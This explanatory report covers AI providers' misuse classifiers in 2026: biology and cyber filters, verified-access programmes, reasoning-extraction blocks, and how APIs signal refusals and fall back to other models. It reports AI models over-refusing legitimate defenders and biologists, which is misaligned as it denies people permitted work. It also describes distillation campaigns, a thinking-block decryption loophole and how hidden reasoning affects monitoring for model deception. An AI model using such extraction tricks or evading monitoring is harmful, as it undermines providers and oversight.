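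Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and analysts who rarely ask about biology. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the decision not to wait, though he calls the range of blocked biology questions sometimes "comically" broad. He argues that users should compare the filtered Fable with Opus, because Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unfiltered Mythos. By his rough estimate, a typical user gets sent to Opus about 5% of the time, and would have had Opus all the time if Fable hadn't been released.

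This works well for a typical user but less well for a biologist. If nearly all of a biologist's questions go to Opus, Fable 5 offers them almost no benefit, while colleagues in physics or software get a much stronger assistant. The comparison also treats the alternative as permanent, but Anthropic described a delay of weeks or months, so a biologist would have lost little by waiting for a more precise filter.

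Researchers objected soon after the launch. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* links the backlash to Anthropic promoting the model's lead in drug discovery and scientific research while diverting questions about biological and chemical research to an older model. Two months later, in an August announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic said researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models for the time being.

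Security researchers also complain that the filters slow down defenders more than attackers. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) argues that AI agents greatly speed up research and exploit-writing for red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. A red team that meets a block loses that speed, while a criminal can look for a model with weaker filters. This objection is strong for the vulnerabilities that, according to Anthropic, several models could find, but weak for attacks that only the most capable models could carry out.

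Anthropic's August explanation doesn't include an estimate of how many dangerous requests the wide margin stopped. Outsiders can see much of the inconvenience the margin caused, but without that estimate they can't judge whether it was worthwhile.

### A study of refusals in a cyber-defence competition

The best numbers on blocked defenders come from research on AI refusals in general. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) covers 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams keep computer systems running while professionals attack them. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was arguably a mistake.

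The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, or about 290. Some other answers were too vague to act on. The rates varied widely by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis (reading a system's records of past activity) | 0% |

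Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". Campbell concludes that the models react to vocabulary rather than to what the user is trying to do. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the words vary with the task, which may also affect refusal. For example, a student analysing malware is more likely to write "payload" than one reading logs. Researchers would have to test the same request with and without these words to separate the two effects.

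Students often wrote that they were on the defending team or in an approved exercise. When the researchers removed these claims of permission from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The claims therefore seemed to make refusal more likely, perhaps because they signalled that the task was risky. However, a set of refused requests would be expected to start with a refusal rate near 100%, not 21.8%. The models may have answered many of them on a second attempt, in which case some of the drop could be due to chance.

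Campbell's post doesn't name the models, so its results can't be attributed to Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company. It also doesn't separate refusals by models from refusals by classifiers, and it appeared in March 2026, before Fable 5 and its filters existed. The results show that defenders can run into many refusals, but not how often today's classifiers cause them.

Anyone, including an attacker, can type "I have permission", so a provider has good reason to ignore the sentence. Campbell suggests that the system around the model should establish permission separately, a recommendation that applies to any filter. Trusted access programmes partly implement it by checking the user in advance.

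### How OpenAI relaxes its cyber filters

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 along with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies can request access for a whole team. Three levels of access existed by May:

- **GPT-5.5 with standard filters** is for the general public.
- **GPT-5.5 with trusted access** is for verified defenders. Its classifiers refuse less often, which allows work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair has fixed a vulnerability.
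- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** is for a smaller group, initially defenders of critical infrastructure, and allows authorised penetration testing and red teaming.

In OpenAI's example with the React flaw, standard GPT-5.5 won't write the exploit. For a verified defender with trusted access, GPT-5.5 provides the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the defender then asks it to run the attack against a live website, it declines and offers to help check systems the defender owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for the live attack.

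OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and says it isn't meant to be much better at hacking. A separate model was useful because switching off a classifier doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

The request in the last example names a website but includes no evidence that the site's owner has agreed to the test. The company has verified the person and monitors for misuse, but knowing who someone is doesn't establish whether a particular attack is legal. OpenAI says that wider access requires more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

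Some requests stay blocked even for verified defenders, including those for stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI also requires account protection that resists phishing (the use of fake messages or websites to steal logins). This matters because anyone who takes over a verified account also gets its relaxed filters.

The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the company's launch announcement. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra the company's first model at "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of cyber risk. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a model called GPT-6 Cyber in a comparison of test scores,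 and the name suggests a more permissive version like GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### How Anthropic relaxes its cyber filters

Anthropic's equivalent began in April 2026 with a single level of access. It covered only Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic described it as free. In October the company divided it into three tiers and added Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions:

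| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
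| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An independent bug hunter can get Defense Access with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A penetration testing firm can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because they defend their systems rather than attack them.

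Even the highest tier excludes some uses, including extortion, election interference, attacks that overload a service, and mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cyber filters, so the biology filter still applies to a verified penetration tester who asks about virology. The filters can also mistakenly flag work that a verified user's tier allows.

By default, approval covers only the organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly, since those customers could then use the relaxed filters without being vetted themselves. Anthropic also requires members to let it store their data so it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations.

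Companies can also use Mythos indirectly, without joining the programme. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a company's code and suggests repairs. It is open to Claude Enterprise customers. This is probably safer than open access because the product limits what customers can ask for. In August, Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

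### Access for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer for access. Anthropic promised a biology programme at Fable 5's launch but had enrolled only its first participants by September. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives life science professionals access to Mythos with a filter designed for research and development, and the cyber filters stay on. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply.

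OpenAI is more selective about who gets access in biology than in cybersecurity. An individual security researcher can verify their identity online, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers these institutions' biosafety and security controls before granting access, and researchers without a suitable institution can't use the program. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard filters cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

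These programmes also give the companies influence over who can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that defenders used to gain an advantage mainly through talent, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to the best models. Under Anthropic's rules, a small penetration testing company without an accreditation or a public credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and show recent client work. Such a company founded six months ago would fail the first condition, however good its testers, and would have to compete for clients against established firms that can use Mythos.

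## Why can asking a model for its reasoning trigger a refusal?

Anthropic refuses some requests because of the kind of text they ask for, whatever their subject. For example, a classifier may stop a developer's request that Claude decide whether a customer is due a refund and write out all its private reasoning in the answer. Anthropic calls this reasoning extraction and blocks it because competitors can train their own models on the reasoning.

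### Reasoning, summaries and explanations

Before answering a hard question, a current language model usually writes notes in which it tries approaches and checks results. Developers call these notes its reasoning, thinking or chain of thought. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* explains that they are ordinary text. The model has learned to write them before its answer, along with markers that software uses to separate the two. Because this separation is partly a learned habit, a prompt can sometimes get the model to put its notes in the answer.

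Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, returned its full reasoning to developers. Claude 4 models return a summary instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). A different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original reasoning, as Anthropic's *Thinking* explains. Recent Claude models return the summary only if the developer asks for it.

The explanation in a model's answer differs from both its full reasoning and the summary of that reasoning, because the model writes it for the reader. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists the three divisions that lead to the result, 21, and the answer explains the method. The full reasoning might also contain a false start that appears in neither the summary nor the answer.

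### Why companies hide the reasoning

A competitor that trains a model on the final answer to that problem teaches it that the result is 21. If the training data includes the full reasoning, the model can also learn how to choose a method and catch mistakes on other problems. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies training on reasoning it had paid to develop.

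Anthropic says competitors have tried to do this with Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The table gives the details from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
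| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, including prompts to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding and tool use; later, attempts to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These are Anthropic's own figures, and Fortune (2026) reports them as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for US export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

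MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say that MiniMax sought Claude's reasoning. If the figures are right, a filter on requests for reasoning would have affected only a minority of the traffic.

Such a filter also has trouble telling a distiller from an ordinary customer. Anthropic's example of a prompt, similar to those it saw in the campaigns, asks for data analysis supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". One such prompt looks harmless, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A classifier that reads a single conversation can't detect these patterns, though Anthropic has separate tools that look for them.

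### Which prompts trigger the filter

When the filter stops a request, the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the common causes:

- a thinking, reasoning or scratchpad section for the model to fill in before it answers
- a field called "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" in the input to a tool or in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data
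- a request for the model's private notes or a running log of its reasoning
- a request for the reasoning verbatim or in full.

Developers may not notice that their prompts contain these instructions, because the wording can be in a tool's description or in a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions that someone else may have written.

Many of these instructions were useful with older models. In 2022, researchers popularised telling a model to "think step by step", which often improved its answers. Developers added a reasoning field before the answer field for the same reason. Fable models always have thinking switched on, so they probably don't need the extra field to answer accurately. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers who switch to Fable 5 to check their old prompts and skills for instructions to show the model's thinking.

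Anthropic reports few false positives in this category, but it defines the category by what is requested, regardless of who sends the request. Blocking a developer's innocent request for full reasoning may therefore count as a correct detection. If so, the filter could block many honest developers and still have few false positives.

### Rewriting an ordinary prompt

Suppose a shop uses Claude to handle refund requests, with this prompt:

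> Decide whether this customer is due a refund. Return JSON with two fields. In "reasoning", write out your full thinking, step by step, before you decide. In "decision", write "refund" or "no refund".

The prompt could trigger the filter because it has a "reasoning" field and asks for the model's full thinking. The shop probably wants to know why Claude made each decision, so that staff can check it. It can ask for that directly:

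> Decide whether this customer is due a refund. Return JSON with two fields. In "decision", write "refund" or "no refund". In "evidence", quote the rule in our refund policy that applies, and state the facts of the order that meet or fail it.

Anthropic's documentation allows requests for the evidence behind a result, a short explanation, or a summary of the model's actions. The new version is also easier to check, because staff can compare a quoted rule and a purchase date with the shop's records.

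If the shop's programmers also want to see how Claude reached a decision, they can set the API's "display" option to "summarized" and read a summary of its reasoning. For long tasks, the "updates" setting returns short progress notes that the model writes between steps, which can replace a running log of its thoughts. If the filter still refuses a reworded prompt, Anthropic asks developers to contact its support team.

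### Why Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 as the fallback for reasoning extraction, cyber and biology requests (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic now recommends no fallback model for reasoning extraction and tells developers to change the prompt.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't give a reason, but the filter's purpose suggests one. A weaker model is worse at writing exploits, but its reasoning can still be useful to a competitor, so sending the request to that model would give a distiller some of what they wanted. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also have the filter and might refuse the same prompt.

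An outright refusal is also less of a problem for an honest developer here than in biology. The shop can reword its refund prompt and get an answer from the model it chose, but a virologist's question is still about viruses however it is worded.

### Older benchmark prompts

Many benchmarks were written when asking for written reasoning improved scores, so their prompts may tell the model to reason in its answer before giving a final choice. A prompt that asks for this reasoning in full, in a marked section, closely matches the causes of refusals that Anthropic lists. The filter could refuse a harmless history question because of the standard instructions around it.

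It's less clear whether a milder instruction, such as "show your work" on a maths problem, would trigger a refusal. Anthropic allows explanations of an answer, and the steps of a solution can count as one. However, the Fable 5 guide warns that asking the model to "explain its internal reasoning" can trigger a refusal. An evaluator would have to test the exact wording on the exact model.

No evaluator appears to have publicly reported losing benchmark answers to refusals for reasoning extraction. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, attributes the interference in independent tests of Fable 5 to filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. Reasoning-extraction refusals may be rare in benchmarks, or evaluators may not have recorded the category of each refusal.

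### Errors when a developer edits a conversation

Anthropic also protects the reasoning with a check that doesn't use a classifier. The API returns Claude's full reasoning encrypted, in what Anthropic calls a thinking block. The developer's program can't read the block, but sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

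This gave distillers another way to get the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, someone who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now returns an error if a block comes back with standing instructions, tools or earlier messages that differ from those that produced it.

Ordinary software can fail this check. For example, a coding tool might put the current time in its standing instructions and update it before every request. Each update changes the text before all the earlier thinking blocks, so they all fail. Anthropic suggests leaving the original instructions alone and adding the new time in a later message. Many harnesses also replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets long, which Anthropic says is probably the most common reason developers need to change their software.

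Developers can also have the API drop the affected blocks and continue, but Claude then works without that part of its earlier reasoning. When a bug in Claude Code kept dropping thinking blocks, Anthropic found that Claude continued with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The check applies to every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation from new accounts. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block works only in the account that created it or a linked one, so distillers can't reuse their blocks from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. This restriction also helps protect private information in the reasoning if someone leaks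 a transcript.

### How OpenAI has handled these requests

In September 2024, days after o1-preview came out, OpenAI emailed some ChatGPT users who had asked about the model's hidden reasoning, telling them to "halt this activity" or risk losing access to it, PC Gamer reported. One user said that using the words "reasoning trace" was enough to cause a warning. Others, including Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, confirmed this, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024). Some users said that just asking about the model's "reasoning" had the same effect. These accounts come from users, so they don't establish exactly what triggered the warnings.

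An email like this warns a person that they could lose access, whereas Anthropic's filter stops one request and gives the developer the request's category. A developer can fix a prompt more easily with that category than with a general warning about the terms of use.

OpenAI's newer models may still filter requests related to their reasoning. *What Is Reasoning* reports that safety filters blocked a request for GPT-5.6 to check the post's spelling and grammar. The post discusses how hidden reasoning can leak, so a filter may have mistaken proofreading for an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. But this is one anecdote, and the post doesn't say which filter blocked the request.

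### Do developers need the full reasoning?

Willison objected to OpenAI's decision in 2024 because he builds software on these models and wants to know how they process his prompts. If the shop's program refuses a valid refund, for example, the full reasoning might show that Claude misread a date. A summary could leave that detail out, and the programmer couldn't check it against the original. Researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, because they get only summaries from recent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

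The objection is stronger for agents that act with little supervision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A company that runs an agent on a hidden-reasoning model can't use that method fully and has to rely on the provider for it.

OpenAI replied in 2024 that hiding the reasoning helps keep it useful for monitoring. If the company trained the model to make its reasoning suitable for users, the model might learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. So OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning unaltered, and didn't want to show it to users in that form. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it would partly make up for them by teaching the model to include useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers. Anthropic says its summaries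 of the reasoning preserve the key ideas and add little delay.

OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to train the reasoning for public display, but it doesn't rule out showing the unaltered text to developers who understand what it is. The risk of distillation is a better reason for withholding it from them, because a distiller can pose as a developer. The summary and a request for evidence will often be enough for an ordinary bug, but they are a weaker substitute for detecting deliberate deception by a model, because the summary could omit the sign of it. Developers who need the full text can use open-weight models, which show their reasoning and whose weights anyone can download.

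## What does a developer see when a filter fires, and what can the harness do next?

When a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's models, the developer's program receives an ordinary response with a label that marks it as a refusal and usually names the broad subject. The harness can then stop, change the request or send it to another model. OpenAI and Google use different signals, mostly errors.

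### What Anthropic's API returns

Web servers attach a status code to every response. A 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. Anthropic returns a classifier refusal with code 200, so a program has to check the contents of the response to detect the refusal.

The `stop_reason` field records why the model stopped writing. After a classifier refusal, its value is "refusal", and another field, `stop_details`, contains a category and a short explanation. If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the response contains no answer text.

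Anthropic writes the explanation for people and warns that programs shouldn't depend on its wording. In June, Bricken and colleagues showed a refusal that mentioned "violative cyber content", while Anthropic's current example says that the request "could enable cyber harm". A program that searched for the word "violative" would miss the newer version. The categories are more stable:

| Category | Subject of the request | Charge if blocked before any output? |
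|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other attacks | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Work that could help develop a competing AI model | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Writing out the model's private reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other subjects that Anthropic's usage policy covers | No |
| null (an empty value) | No named category fits | No |

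A program that looks only for a named category will miss refusals with a null category, so Anthropic recommends checking `stop_reason` first.

The stop reason "refusal" doesn't always show whether a classifier or the model refused. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June that both kinds of refusal could have this stop reason, and that the category showed which classifier was responsible. Anthropic's current documentation attributes the stop reason to classifiers, but says some of these refusals have no category. A developer who wants to count only classifier refusals should therefore keep refusals without a category separate. A model can also decline in ordinary text, which no field records.

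Many companies monitor their software by counting error codes, but this misses refusals because they return HTTP status 200, the code for success. A pharmacy's chatbot could refuse every question about toxic doses, and the company's dashboard would show no errors. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to track the difference between the two counts. If a program logs 200 refusals and 180 fallback answers, 20 requests went unanswered.

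### Which refusals cost money

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. It now charges for the input tokens of these requests in the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, to disrupt people who try to get around the filters at scale. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the developer pays for the input tokens and the output tokens so far, whatever the category.

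The charge can add up in long tasks because each request repeats the conversation. If a harness resends a 100,000-token conversation five times and gets a biology refusal each time, the developer pays for 500,000 input tokens, before any discount, and receives no answer. Every refused request, billed or not, also counts against the developer's rate limit, the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time.

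Changing models also adds cost because the new model can't use the old one's prompt cache, a processed copy of the conversation's beginning that providers can keep to make the next request cheaper. A switch to Opus therefore normally means processing the conversation again. Bricken and colleagues put the price of creating a cache at 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long it lasts, and the price of reading one at 10% of the normal input price. For a 100,000-token conversation, creating a new short-lived cache would cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 for reading an existing one.

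When a developer moves a refused conversation to another model, Anthropic refunds part of the cost through what it calls fallback credit, which covers the part of the conversation that the first model had already cached. Anthropic gives no credit for refusals by Haiku 5.5, so developers pay the full cost of moving those conversations.

### What OpenAI returns

OpenAI's signals have changed during 2026 and differ between its API and Codex, its coding tool. When OpenAI rerouted requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, it said developers could see the responding model in their API request logs. Codex also compared the model named in the server's response with the one the user had requested. If they differed, it showed one warning per turn, according to *Add per-turn notice when a request is downgraded to a fallback model*, a change to Codex's code. At first, only an early test version of the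 command-line tool had this warning.

With GPT-5.6, Codex may instead tell the user that a request needs additional safety checks. If the checks pass, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". The user may also get a button that retries the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI says Codex won't silently switch models through this control.

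A developer can learn little from the notice about the request that triggered it. If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky, the extra checks may run on every request it sends to the larger GPT-5.6 models, regardless of subject.

The API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", which can have two meanings, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. For most organisations, it means OpenAI has temporarily suspended their access. For organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it can also mean a classifier blocked one request, sometimes after the answer had begun. Rewording might help with a single block but not with a suspension, so a developer needs to find out which one occurred.

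An app can reduce the damage from a suspension by sending a `safety_identifier`, a stable code for each of its users. After human review and warnings, OpenAI may then suspend one user instead of the whole organisation. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user broke its biology rules, every later request to GPT-5 with that user's code returns an "identifier blocked" error. OpenAI's *Safety checks* said in mid-2026 that the company had no way to unblock an individual code.

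GPT-6 Astra has further checks that can interrupt an agent during a task. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT and Codex ask the user to review the flagged action, whereas a task running through the API stops. The checks can also wrongly flag work unrelated to security. They cover unauthorised behaviour by the agent as well as misuse by the user, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the developer asked for something forbidden.

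### What Google returns

Google's newer Interactions API reports a block as an error with code 400, which ordinary error monitoring will count. Google's *Safety settings* lists four reasons for a block: "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist". "Safety" can refer to the request or the answer, and the other three refer only to the request. The older Gemini API returned code 200 and put the reason inside the response, according to a 2024 reply in the Google developer forum thread *FinishReason*. A developer who moves to the newer API must therefore look for blocks in a different place.

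Google Cloud's version gives more detail about a blocked answer, including scores for the probability and severity of each type of harm. In one example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, an answer scored about 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. Developers can also choose the threshold at which these filters act. Google doesn't change the filters for a model version it has already released.

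But these adjustable filters cover subjects such as harassment and hate speech, and they are off by default on recent models. Google's list has no separate category for hacking or biology, so developers can't learn from it what they would see if the misuse defences on Gemini 4 Carbon blocked a request.

### What Anthropic doesn't show

Anthropic's refusal gives the broad subject but leaves out three things a developer might want to know:

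- The response contains neither the classifier's score nor the threshold, so a borderline case looks the same as an obvious attack.
- It doesn't identify the passage that triggered the filter, which could be in the latest message, an old file or a tool's description.
- Anthropic doesn't publish a table of the fallback model it recommends for each model and category. Developers can look up which fallback models are permitted, but they learn which one the default setting chose only from the response.

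The first two omissions probably make the filters harder to evade. If every refusal came with a score, an attacker could reword a request repeatedly and keep the changes that lowered the score. Google's scores are less risky because developers can turn those filters off anyway.

A developer can still search for the passage by removing parts of the conversation and retrying. If one of 16 files triggers the filter by itself, testing half of the remaining files each time finds it in four attempts. This may not work when the classifier reacts to a combination, such as a harmless script and an instruction to run it on someone else's server. The attempts also count against the rate limit, and refusals in the three billed categories cost money. A good starting point is whatever the harness added just before the first refusal.

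### Stopping, rewording or switching models

Stopping makes sense when a weaker answer would be worse than none. For example, a hospital that has tested only Fable 5 for summarising patient records may not want an untested model to take over. The program can tell the user the request failed and pass it to a person.

Rewording a request works best when the developer controls whatever triggered the filter. For example, the developer whose refund prompt asked for private reasoning may be able to get the result they want with different instructions. Resending the same request to the same model usually leads to another refusal.

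Anthropic offers three fallback methods for requests that another model can answer. The simplest is server-side fallback. The developer adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request, and Anthropic reruns the request on another model before replying, so the program sends one request and receives one response. The setting can be "default", which follows Anthropic's recommendation for the category, or a list of up to three permitted models. This method is available on Anthropic's own API and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, but not for Haiku 5.5.

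The second method uses Anthropic's SDK (software development kit), a code library for calling the API. The developer lists the fallback models once, and the library resends refused requests from the developer's side. This works on any platform that offers the models. The library can also keep a record of which model accepted the conversation and use that model for later turns, if the developer's code passes the same record with each request.

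A developer can instead write the retry by hand. The program checks for "refusal", resends the request to another model and uses that model for the rest of the conversation. It also has to claim the fallback credit itself. On Amazon's Bedrock service, it does this with a single-use token included in the refusal, as AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes. The program must use the token within five minutes, with exactly the same instructions, messages and tools, except that it can add the unfinished answer at the end for the second model to continue. If the token fails, the program gets an error and can retry without it at the higher price.

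Server-side fallback sends a request to Opus only when a classifier refuses it, not when Fable 5 is overloaded or has another technical failure. If Opus is overloaded when Fable refuses, the developer receives the refusal, with a `recommended_model` field that names a model to try directly.

### When the filter stops an answer partway

A refusal in the middle of an answer leaves the harness with unfinished text or an incomplete command. Anthropic tells developers to discard this partial output if they have no fallback. With server-side fallback, the result depends on whether the program is streaming the answer.

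When a response is streamed, the user may already have read the first part, so the API keeps it. A marker called a fallback block shows where the first model stopped, and the second model continues from there. But the message at the start of the stream lists Fable 5 as the model, so a program that records the model's name only at the start will attribute the whole answer to Fable, even though Opus finished it.

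When the program waits for the complete answer, the API removes Fable's unfinished text, and Opus answers from the beginning without that text in its input. The developer still pays for what Fable wrote.

Agents need extra care because their answers can include tool calls, which are instructions for the harness to run something. If the filter stopped Fable while it was writing a command to delete temporary files, the harness might receive only the beginning. Bricken and colleagues warn that software can't read an unfinished tool call properly. When the harness sends the conversation back, it should leave out any of its own tool calls from before the switch, along with the first model's reasoning. It must keep the fallback block in its original place, because the API uses it to check the reasoning on either side.

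### Sticky routing

After one refusal, Fable 5 would probably refuse the next turn of the same conversation too. To avoid paying for that attempt, Anthropic's API records which model took over and sends later turns straight to it. This is called sticky routing, and it applies to later requests that also have a `fallbacks` setting.

Anthropic keeps the routing record for about an hour. The record contains the name of the model that answered and a hash, a short code calculated from the conversation's text, but not the conversation itself. If a harness shortens or rewrites old messages, the new hash may not match the stored one, and the next request may go to Fable. Anthropic warns that the first model can be tried again at any time, even without such a change.

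With sticky routing, a few refusals can change which model answers many more requests. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks of 100 requests each, and Fable refuses the 50th request in 10 of them. That is 10 refusals in 10,000 requests, or 0.1%. If the routing lasts until each task ends, Opus answers 51 requests in each affected task, including the refused one, for a total of 510, or 5.1% of all requests. A developer who reserved only enough Opus capacity for the refused requests could run out.

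Sticky turns also complicate Anthropic's advice to compare the number of refusals with the number of fallback answers. They add fallback answers without adding refusals, so the comparison can miss requests that no model answered. A developer should count sticky turns separately.

### Subagents and batches

A coding agent can divide its work among subagents, which are copies of a model with their own tasks and conversations. Each subagent needs its own fallback setting, because model calls made while a tool is running don't inherit the main agent's setting. Bricken and colleagues explain that if a subagent reviewing security code gets a refusal, only that subagent moves to Opus. The main agent and the other subagents stay on Fable, so both models can work on one task at the same time.

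Requests sent outside the main conversation can also lack a fallback. Programmers often write separate code for a "try again" button or background jobs, and may forget to add the fallback setting there. Anthropic advises including the setting in every request instead of relying on a shared switch that some code might not check.

Refusals work differently in a batch, which is a large set of requests that the provider processes together without an immediate reply, such as 50,000 product descriptions to translate. Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded", even though its stop reason is "refusal", so a program that counts successful items will include refusals. Server-side fallback isn't available for batches, and an item with it enabled returns an error. The developer has to collect the refused items and send them to another model, without fallback credit.

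### Claude's apps and Claude Code

Fallback is on by default in Claude's apps and in Claude Code. Anthropic says that after a switch, a label on the answer shows which model wrote it, and the model menu stays on Opus until the user changes it. In these products, Anthropic currently uses Opus 5 for blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 for blocked cyber requests.

Users can turn off the "Switch models when a message is flagged" setting. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose a less capable model. Someone using Claude Code to compare Fable with Opus would probably prefer a pause, because a switch would mix the two models' work.

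A developer who tries a prompt in the Claude app and then uses it in a program can get different results. When a filter fires, the app answers through Opus, but the program receives an empty refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

### A coding agent opens a file of exploit code

Suppose a developer asks an agent running on Fable 5 to repair a failing test in a website's upload feature. One test file contains an old exploit, which the team uses to check that an earlier vulnerability is still closed. The harness has server-side fallback to Opus 4.8 and doesn't stream answers. This invented example follows the response format that Anthropic documents:

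| Step | What happens | Where the developer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5 asks to read the test file | The response names Fable 5 in its `model` field and contains the tool call |
| 2 | The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the next request | The harness's own log |
| 3 | The classifier refuses before Fable 5 writes anything, and Opus 4.8 answers | `model` names Opus 4.8; a fallback block names both models and the category "cyber"; `usage.iterations` lists both attempts |
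| 4 | Opus asks to run the tests, and the harness sends the results to the API | The harness's log |
| 5 | Sticky routing sends this request straight to Opus | `model` names Opus 4.8; `usage.iterations` has a "fallback_message" entry and no entry for Fable 5; there is no new fallback block |
| 6 | The routing record expires and Fable 5 gets another try | If the classifier refuses again, a new fallback block appears and `usage.iterations` again lists both models |

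In step 3, the stop reason is no longer "refusal", because Opus has answered. A program that counts only "refusal" stop reasons would find none in the whole task. The response still records the refusal in the fallback block and in `usage.iterations`, which lists every attempt to answer the request. In that list, the refused attempt is an ordinary "message" entry and the answer from Opus is a "fallback_message" entry.

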